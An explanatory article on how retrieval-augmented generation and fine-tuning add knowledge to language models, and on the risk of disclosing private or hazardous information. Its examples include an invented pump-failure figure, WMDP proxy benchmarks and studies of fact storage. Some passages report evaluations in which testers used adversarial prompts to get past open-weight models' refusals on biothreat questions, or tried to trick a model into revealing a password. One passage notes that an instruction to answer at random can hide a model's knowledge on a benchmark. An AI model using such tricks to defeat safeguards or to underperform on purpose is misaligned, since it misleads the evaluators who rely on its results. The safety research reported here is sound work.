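# Retrieval-augmented generation, domain-specific fine-tuning and the risk of disclosing hazardous information

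## What a language model knows and what it will say

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Organisations often want a model to answer questions in a field that its original training covered thinly, or from records that its training never included, and they have two main ways to add this knowledge. When someone asks a question, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents in a collection and adds them to the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Both methods can make a general assistant useful in a specialist field, but they can also lead it to disclose information that its developer or the data's owner wants to withhold, such as a trade secret or technical detail that could help someone build a weapon.

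### How a model is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A convenient example is gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it from end to end. Its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each token coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The context is the input text, including the question and any documents. The weights are the numbers the model uses to turn a context into probabilities, and gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them.

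Most of the information in a language model's weights comes from pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a slightly higher probability to the token that came next in the text. For gpt-oss-120b, this took trillions of tokens and 2.1 million hours of processor time. The weights come to encode facts that help predict the text, and whatever the model can then state without a document in the context is its parametric knowledge.

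That knowledge has a cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, which is June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b. The weights can also lack earlier information, such as a 2019 report that was never in the training text.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, whether or not the continuation is a helpful answer. Developers therefore train it again, on examples of good answers and with rewards for preferred outputs. Part of this later work is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Refusal training changes what the model outputs when such a request arrives. It does not go through the weights and take the underlying knowledge out, and much of the trouble with disclosure starts there. The base model, in any discussion of RAG or fine-tuning, is the model as it stood before somebody added either one, usually with its refusal training already in place. (Some developers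 use the term more narrowly, for a model straight out of pretraining.)

### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and change its weights. A closed model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, where the provider can monitor requests, filter answers and limit use. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most releases leave out the training code and data. They also list closed services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, so outsiders can add knowledge to some closed models too.

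A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Copies persist, fixes reach only those who choose to install them, and the developer can no longer see how people use the model. Size still limits, to some extent, who can use an open model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Few people could run a model that large at home, let alone retrain it, and Tse and colleagues accordingly expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to come mostly from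 well-resourced actors.

The research organisation Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index of capability. The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at four to seven, down from its earlier measurement of six to ten. If those gaps hold, a skill now found only in models whose providers monitor their use will be available in well under a year in models whose weights anyone can alter.

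### What it takes to disclose a fact

A harmless, invented example can help separate the parts of the problem. A utility called Tarnwick Water runs a pump called the P-7, which the manufacturer's public data sheet rates for 25 bar. Tarnwick's engineers have learned from years of repairs that the casing cracks at 38 bar, and have recorded that figure only in the company's private maintenance reports. What would have to happen for a general-purpose model to answer "38 bar" when somebody asks at what pressure the casing cracks?

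To give a figure from the company's internal reports, a model must have the information in its weights or its context. Pretraining could not supply it, even with a later cutoff, because the reports never left the company. Somebody would have to fine-tune the model on the reports, or put the right page into its context by hand or through a retrieval system. The model must also be able to find the figure, read it correctly and connect it with the question. Finally, its training and instructions must make it likely to state the figure.

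A model can meet two of these conditions and fail the third. Commonly, it is willing to answer but doesn't know the answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong, and gave no clear answer to the remaining 5% or so. If asked about the P-7, a model like that would very likely give a pressure, and the pressure would very likely be wrong.

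SimpleQA cannot show whether the missing facts were absent from the weights or present but not recalled. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text on certain biology topics. They skipped the instruction training in which developers usually teach refusals, so ignorance is the natural explanation for the models' poor results on those topics. The same models did well when the researchers placed a passage with the answer in the context.

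Less obviously, a model may fail to answer correctly even when the answer is in its context. Given the maintenance report, it might still return the 25 bar from a neighbouring line or mistake a test pressure for the failure pressure. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately caused a more severe failure by applying circuit breaking to some models. This is a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the internal processing of text on a chosen subject. These models struggled with the biology questions even when the passage they were given contained the answer.

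Information in the weights can be just as hard to use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether the weights held a fact by giving the model the original passage up to that fact and having it supply the missing piece, either as a completion or as an answer to a direct question. They tested recall with four ordinary questions, using two phrasings in each direction. For example, a model may correctly name the club where Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band first played at that club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, held 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning. With that reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they held but could not directly recall.

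Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A model was counted as holding a fact if it succeeded on either completion task, but as recalling it only if it answered all four questions correctly. The best models held obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones, but the difference in recall between the two often exceeded 25%. This difference is harder to attribute to scoring, since the same rules applied to both. Specialised technical knowledge is mostly obscure, so a model that fails a plain question about it may still hold the answer, and a different prompt may elicit it.

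Calderon and colleagues also found that models used reasoning to get some facts right that no test had shown to be stored in their weights. They consider these answers less reliable. A model could similarly estimate the P-7's failure pressure from the thickness and metal of its casing, if those were public, or guess 38 by luck. Someone who cannot see the maintenance reports cannot tell such a guess from a disclosure.

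Refusal training aims to stop a model from sharing hazardous knowledge that it still has. As part of its safety testing, OpenAI put long questions about the creation of biological threats to three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2). The models had no web access or extra training, and OpenAI's testers used adversarial prompts to get past their refusals. The models then seemed able to put together relevant information for all five stages that the questions covered. This knowledge was already in their weights, even when they refused to share it. OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. These did comparably well, but they could browse the web during the test, so their answers are weaker evidence of what the weights held.

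Whether a model discloses information can also depend on an instruction in the context. In another of OpenAI's tests, the context contained a password and an instruction not to reveal it, and a user tried to trick the model into revealing it. The larger gpt-oss model withheld the password in 96.5% of trials and the smaller in 94.7%. Tarnwick might rely on such an instruction, since there is no reason for ordinary refusal training to cover the cracking of a pump. Even with a failure rate of a few per cent, an outsider who can keep asking could eventually get the information.

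### Hazardous information and its stand-ins

Hazardous information is information that would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm, for instance with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or by attacking computer systems. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher may need the same virology as an attacker, and network defenders study the flaws that intruders would exploit.

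Dual-use knowledge is poorly served by a simple choice between answering and refusing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, in use since GPT-5, that judges the answer instead of the asker's apparent intent. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards safe help, often a general answer without actionable detail. OpenAI reports safer answers to dual-use questions and fewer needless refusals. Models are still inconsistent, though. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that keeps the task fixed while the stated intent shifts from benign to malicious, some models reversed their behaviour after a minor rewording, so a single refusal or answer is weak evidence of what a model will disclose.

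A model's hazardous knowledge is also hard to measure because publishing a set of truly sensitive questions and answers would help attackers, while keeping it private would prevent most researchers from using it. The usual compromise is a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge that should rise and fall with the hazardous kind. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They divided knowledge into general science that any model should keep, dangerous detail that nobody should publish, and a middle category of precursors, neighbours and components of that detail. The questions come from the middle category, and experts removed any that looked sensitive.

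WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but, despite its name, has no nuclear part. In the first version of the paper, it has 4,157 four-option questions. Later users work with 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues tested whether their public biology questions were a good proxy for more sensitive ones, using 122 questions they had withheld as too dangerous to publish. They applied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge, to two models. In one, accuracy on the public questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Before and after unlearning, each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two models and one subject.

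WMDP's known weakness is the way its answer options are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. A separate count in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42%. That paper also examined 172 questions that a small model answered correctly in every ordering of the options. The model still answered 39 of them correctly in every ordering after the researchers deleted the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed every item that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868 questions. A score in the forties on the full biology set may therefore reflect little more than test-taking tricks.

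In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology part of the test, well beyond what answer length can explain, so they plainly have much of the knowledge. But the test barely measures willingness to answer, because three of the four models never refused a question and the fourth, gpt-oss-120b, refused only 0.6% in biology and 1.7% in chemistry. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the chemistry part, a forced choice among four options, does not show whether a model could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps.

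Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the test probably lacks what an attacker would need. This holds only if the model gave the best answers it could. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), which presents a safety system called SciGuard, reports that scores on the chemistry questions dropped markedly when the model was instructed to pick an option at random whenever a question looked hazardous, although the instruction did not change the model's weights. A WMDP score alone does not test for hidden knowledge, but Li and colleagues did so in their own unlearned models by training simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

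## How retrieval-augmented generation works

RAG changes a model's context but not its weights, so the answer depends heavily on which passages the software finds in the corpus, the collection of documents it searches.

### From a document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, passages short enough that several fit into the context at once. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Short chunks make search more precise but can omit information a reader needs to interpret them. If the P-7's name appears only in the title of a Tarnwick report, someone reading a chunk from page three may learn that the casing cracked at 38 bar but not which pump it belonged to. Some systems therefore overlap neighbouring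 chunks or attach the document's title to each one.

Next, the software builds an index, which makes the chunks quick to search. One kind of index records which words occur in which chunks. The usual way to rank chunks with it is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that adds up a score for each word in the question:

score = Σ IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

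*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives this version of the formula, in which f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and Lavg is the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks in the corpus, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. If Tarnwick has 1,000 chunks, of which 600 contain "pump" and 4 contain "P-7", their weights are 0.5 and 5.4, so a match on "P-7" counts about ten times as much. The constant b sets how heavily the formula penalises long chunks. The higher the constant k₁, the longer repetitions of a word keep adding to the score. With k₁ at 1.2, a word that occurs once in a chunk of average length contributes 45% of its weight, and one that occurs ten times contributes 89%.

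BM25 cannot match "casing cracks" with "housing fractured", because the phrases have no word in common. An index of embeddings can. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training brings the vectors of related texts close together. The software computes a vector for each chunk in advance and one for the question when it arrives. It then compares them, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

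cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top line is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. With toy vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.96 with a failure report at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 with a canteen menu at (0.8, −0.6). Nearly all leading embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so the dot product alone gives the cosine, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Comparing a question with millions of vectors one by one would be slow, so large systems use approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the index and occasionally misses the best match.

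Neither kind of index is better for every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with BM25, correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task with many names, BM25 did slightly better. Its advantage was much larger in a test by Weller and colleagues, which used 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and their tastes, and simple questions such as who likes apples. Two documents answered each question. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. But when the researchers used synonyms in a 46-document version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

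Part of the trouble with embeddings is geometric. Suppose that, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some question should put exactly those k on top, each scoring at least 2γ more than any other document. Weller and colleagues prove that vectors of d numbers can do this only if

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Any two different sets need question vectors at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many of those. With a million documents and γ at 0.1, a top 100 needs at least 425 numbers per vector and a top 1,000 needs 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Nobody asks a water company for every possible combination of its reports, so the limit probably matters most for questions that tie together otherwise unrelated documents. It doesn't fully explain the result about apples, either.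 Twelve dimensions are enough in principle for the 46-document version, and models with thousands still fail it.

After scoring, the system keeps the best few chunks, commonly five or ten. Many systems first fetch a longer list, say the top 20, and reorder it with a reranker. An embedding model compresses each chunk before any question arrives, whereas a reranker processes the question and chunk together, which is more accurate but too slow for a whole corpus. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions at once, and it matched every question to the right documents. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two results.

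Finally, the system combines the retrieved text and the question into a prompt. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain prompt with an instruction to answer briefly from the relevant context, followed by the five retrieved chunks and then the question. The model answers as it would from any other context.

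### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues wrote the probability of an answer y to a question x as a sum over documents z:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to document z, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y with z in its context. In practice the sum covers only the top few documents. To get p(z|x), the system takes the dot product of the question's vector with each document's vector, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of these values by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

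Suppose an engineer asks what pressure cracks the P-7's casing, and the search returns three chunks with scores of 10.00, 8.75 and 8.05. Those scores give retrieval probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Chunk | Retrieval probability | Probability of answering "38 bar" from it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure report: the casing cracked at 38 bar | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Repair log: mentions 38 bar but not what happened | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
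| Public data sheet: rated for 25 bar | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.695 |

If the search misses the failure report, perhaps because that chunk doesn't include the name "P-7", the remaining probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33 so that they still add up to 1. The chance of "38 bar" then drops to 0.67 × 0.3 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 0.22. If the search also misses the repair log, only the data sheet is left and the chance is 0.05. The model would then most likely answer "25 bar", and could cite a genuine document for it.

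Lewis and colleagues call this version RAG-Sequence. It uses one document at a time for a whole answer, whereas their RAG-Token variant computes the sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several documents. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one document dominated at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the choice of document hardly mattered, apparently because the model could complete the title from its weights. A retrieved passage can therefore help the model produce information already stored in its weights, as well as supply missing facts.

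Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the answering model together, without labels showing which document was right. Most current systems are simpler. They use an existing embedding model and an existing language model, and put the retrieved chunks together in one prompt. The language model then computes its answer from all the chunks, without an explicit sum, and the retrieval scores affect only which chunks are included and in what order. The pump arithmetic therefore helps explain why retrieval matters, but a typical product doesn't calculate those numbers.

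### Long contexts, web search and agents

Some models now accept a million tokens, so a user can often paste in a whole document, or a small corpus, and ask about it. This isn't RAG, because no search selects the text. Which approach works better depends on the model and the question. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a benchmark of 11 models in which weaker models relied more on retrieval and stronger ones did better with the full text. The full text helped most when the task was to compare or reason across passages. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) attributes earlier disagreements between studies to the same difference between models, and adds that open-weight models typically handled long inputs less well and so gained more from retrieval. Retrieval can also cost less, since it often yields a similar answer from far fewer tokens, according to *RAGSmith* (2025). If the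 document is confidential, retrieval has the further advantage of exposing only a few chunks to the model instead of the whole text.

Web search follows much the same steps, but the user's organisation neither chose nor controls the corpus. Results change from day to day, and anyone can publish a page that a search may return. Web search cannot find Tarnwick's reports unless somebody puts them online. Because experiments on the live web are hard to repeat, researchers often test search on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

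The basic pipeline searches once per question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of more elaborate designs, calls this one-shot retrieval and distinguishes it from iterative retrieval, where later searches depend on earlier results. In iterative retrieval, the model works as an agent that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *ITER* (2026) describes recent deep-research agents, which explore many sources to answer one question, as extensions of this pattern. This is still retrieval because the facts reach the model through its context, but the model now decides what to look for and when to stop.

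These agents can do well with BM25, an older keyword-search method. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave models tools to search with BM25, browse the ranked results and read documents. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a five-minute limit per question. Its searches returned 94.7% of the documents it needed as evidence, though it opened or cited only 58.9%. With the older GPT-5, the new setup scored 74.6%, against 58.3% for an earlier agent that also used BM25. Tuning BM25 for long documents and looking further down the ranking both helped considerably.

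An agent may not need an index. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that searched the raw files with ordinary command-line tools, such as one that finds an exact string. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used these tools instead of an embedding search, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The gain came mainly from making better use of the right documents it reached, by searching within them and checking details, rather than from reaching more of them.

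Repeated search affects disclosure as well as accuracy. A one-shot system can use only what a single query retrieves. An agent that finds a pressure of 38 bar in the repair log can search for that figure, find the failure report and connect the two. An agent with access to the file store can also read documents that nobody indexed.

### What this means for sensitive text

In all these designs, the private text stays outside the model's weights, in files or an index, and enters the context only in response to a query. The model can therefore quote it verbatim, which helps both an engineer who needs a precise figure and an outsider who gets the system to answer.

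Operators can also trace an answer to its source by logging the retrieved chunks and asking the model to cite them. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested such citations by requiring models to give the numbers of the lines that supported each answer. Models cited the wrong lines for some correct answers, and when an answer rested on two passages, they sometimes cited only part of the evidence. A log is more dependable than a citation, but it shows only which chunks were in the model's context, not which ones the model used.

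Deleting a document is also straightforward compared with removing a fact from the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues replaced their system's documents without retraining it, then asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With an index of Wikipedia from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with an index from 2018 it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the indexes swapped, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Tarnwick could likewise delete the failure report, but it would have to delete the original file, the index entry and any saved conversation that quoted it. It could also keep the report and use a permission check to exclude it from some users' searches, such as a contractor's.

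Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so removing the corpus leaves the base model as it was, and a thief who copies only the weights gets none of the documents. Deleting a document also cannot remove what the model already has in its weights. On the Natural Questions benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. If a fact in a company's files also appears in public text, deleting it from the corpus may achieve little.

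### Where retrieval fails

The most basic failure is to miss the relevant document. Lawton and colleagues' systems retrieved five chunks from 29.9 million. Without extra training, their average recall, the share of relevant documents that the search returns, was only 19.1% on one set of questions and 17.4% on another. Their embedding models were small, and training them raised the 17.4% to 30.8%, so these numbers are a poor guide to the best current products. They do show that a working pipeline can fail during retrieval, before the language model is involved.

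Questions that need several facts are harder still. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each of three necessary chunks, it finds at least one of them 99% of the time but all three only 51% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues measured this gap on questions about news articles that needed two to four facts each, and concluded that missed evidence limited their RAG systems more than poor reading did. The models did better with long contexts, but the comparison was unequal because those contexts always included every necessary article. The test also had only 50 questions. The researchers also found that chunking hurt performance on questions that identify a document by its author or title, since most chunks contain neither.

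A search can also return distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not answer the question. For a question about the failure pressure of the P-7, a page on the failure pressure of the similar P-8 would be a distractor. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) measures how distracting a passage is by telling a model to give no response if the passage lacks the answer. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives no response. The irrelevant passages that stronger retrievers and rerankers place near the top are more distracting than those from weaker ones, because a passage has to resemble an answer closely to rank that high.

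Estimates of how much distractors reduce accuracy differ widely. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used distractors that a language model wrote for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a set of multi-step news questions fell from 84.0 to 33.0, but gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used real documents instead. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly with only the right document in the context, 74.8% with four random documents added, and 70.7% with four on a similar topic added instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell only from 73.3% to 72.6% with the similar documents. A company's own files are more like the real documents in *MUDDLE* than distractors written for each question, so a loss of a few points seems the better estimate, unless somebody plants misleading text. Agents may lose more accuracy, since *Lost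 in the Noise* found that tools and multi-step planning improved results on clean inputs but made them worse than the plain model's once distractors were present.

Finally, the model may answer from its weights even when the right chunk is in its context. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *FIDES* that models with 7 to 70 billion weights frequently did this in tests when the chunk and the weights conflicted. The conflict is concentrated in the few tokens that carry the answer, which for the P-7 would be the "38". *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same behavior in the leading models of 2024.

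Models also make the opposite mistake of following a wrong document. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a standard RAG system about common misconceptions and gave it text that asserted them. It answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. On a separate set of altered documents, an instruction to override the text where it contradicted established facts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. The same instruction could make answers about Tarnwick less accurate, because the private report is right and the best-known public number, 25 bar, is not the failure pressure.

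Chen and colleagues point out that the final answer alone does not show whether it came from the document or the model's weights. The P-7 is an easy case because the figure exists only in Tarnwick's reports, so a model that has one of them in its context and answers "38 bar" almost certainly took it from there. But much specialised knowledge is partly public, and to find out what the model could already state, an investigator would have to ask the same question without the documents, several times and in different words.

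## How fine-tuning puts domain knowledge into the weights

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A model trained on Tarnwick's maintenance reports could answer "38 bar" with only the question in its context, even after somebody deleted the reports. But running the reports through the model once would probably not be enough. The result depends on the kind of training and on how the text presents the fact.

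### Three kinds of training

Continued pretraining uses plain domain text, such as the reports as they stand, and repeats the next-token exercise of the original training. The aim is to reduce the average loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a report states that the casing cracks at 38 bar. If the model gives "38" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the sum, but if the probability is 0.9, it adds 0.1. The formula weights all tokens equally, so a token in the company's letterhead counts as much as the pressure figure.

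Developers normally put domain knowledge into a model's weights by training it on very large corpora. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) lists medical, legal, mathematical and programming models trained on between 14.9 billion and 620 billion tokens of domain text. A model can learn a field's vocabulary, conventions and often-repeated facts from that much material. By contrast, a water company's reports might total a few hundred thousand tokens, with the crucial figure on one page.

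Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions or instructions paired with the wanted answers. Tarnwick's engineers could pair "At what pressure does the P-7's casing crack?" with "38 bar". The loss is the same, except that it usually counts only the answer's tokens. A few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour noticeably. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 in *Stick to What You Know*. They describe this training as shaping when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confident it sounds. They consider it a poor way to add facts, because a new fact must appear many times in training and these datasets are small. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, report that in 2022 people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained to follow instructions, to those of the raw GPT-3, which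 had 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have stored more facts, so this result also suggests that such training mainly changes how a model answers.

Specialist answers contain a lot of text besides the fact being taught. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) found that in a set of legal questions, citations took up 81% of the total weight in the loss and the answers only 5%. Giving citations, answers and connecting prose equal shares raised one model's score on the taught facts from 0.65 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Training on the answers alone taught the facts about as well, but the model's recall of the right citation fell from 99% to 38%.

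Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no model answers. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version that made chatbots popular, the grader is a second model trained on people's rankings of paired answers. The training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for answer y to question x, and E means the average. KL measures how far the model's output probabilities π have moved from π₀, their values before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. In a technical field, a program can often replace the human rankings by checking a calculation or running the code that the model wrote.

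Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces some of the time. If one answer in a thousand contains "38 bar", a batch of sixteen attempts will include it less than 2% of the time, and the other batches will contain no correct answer to reinforce. The method is therefore better for improving skills such as step-by-step fault diagnosis, or the recall of facts already in the weights, than for adding a private figure. It can also encourage guessing if the grader scores both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero.

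### Training a small correction with LoRA

All three kinds of training can adjust every weight, but this takes far more memory than running the model, because the software must keep several extra numbers for each weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the expense. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices, or grids of numbers, that contain them:

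W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the frozen matrix, and B and A are the thin matrices that training fills in. A W of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% as many. Their product is a correction the same size as W, but it can change W in only 16 independent directions. The constant α scales the correction. Heimann and Jacob used a rank of 128 and an α of 256, settings that double the product BA. For a matrix of this size, that rank would mean about a million trainable numbers.

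LoRA makes fine-tuning much more widely available. Guruprakash and Krithika note that LoRA, combined with compression of the frozen weights, lets someone fine-tune a model of 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor. The thin matrices can also stay in a separate file. Deleting that file restores the base model, and anyone with the same base model can copy the file to get whatever the training added.

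### Why one reading is rarely enough

A model's weights usually have enough room for domain knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. By that estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more factual knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. It is harder to store a fact so that the model can recall it when asked an ordinary question.

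The classic demonstration is an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, reworded and with the sentences shuffled, the models answered 96.6% correctly. Rewording without shuffling gave 41%, and five shuffled copies without rewording gave 70%. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the single biographies did not help, and neither did LoRA or full fine-tuning on the questions.

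To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In models trained on the single biographies, a classifier could predict a person's employer only from the activity just before the employer appeared in the text, not from the activity at the person's name. These models had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the name. In models trained on the varied biographies, a classifier could predict all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

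Tarnwick's reports could easily cause the same problem. Suppose the name "P-7" appears only in each report's title, followed by a date, a depot, an engineer's initials and then the failure pressure. A model might learn to produce "38 bar" after that sequence, and so complete the sentence for anyone who supplied the report's opening, but still fail when asked about the P-7. The remedy is to restate the fact in several ways with the pump's name beside it, such as "The P-7's casing fails at 38 bar" and "At 38 bar, expect cracks in a P-7".

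Allen-Zhu and Li also found two conditions that improved recall. Mixing questions and answers into the original training, instead of adding them later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person. Including several differently worded biographies of some people also improved recall for others who had only one. Today's base models are trained on many facts in varied wording, so they should be less fragile than these small models, which were trained only on biographies. Later experiments on ordinary models still show that repeating the same documents works poorly.

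### Reversed questions and separate facts

Restating a fact does not teach a model to recall it in reverse if every version puts the two halves in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a fictitious piece of music, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences gave the description first and the name second, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions. When a question reversed the training order, accuracy was close to zero, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The models could answer in either order when the fact was in the context.

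A model trained only on sentences in which "P-7" comes before "38 bar" could therefore be able to give the P-7's failure pressure but not to name the pump that fails at 38 bar. Newer models still have a milder form of this weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but did equally well on both when picking the answer from a list. Someone who gave such a model a list of Tarnwick's pumps might get an answer that the open question did not produce.

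Several methods partly overcome the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data for a model with a billion weights and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that successful models store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact that works both ways, and that the training must make the model predict each half from the other. For a small corpus, the practical solution is to write important facts in both directions.

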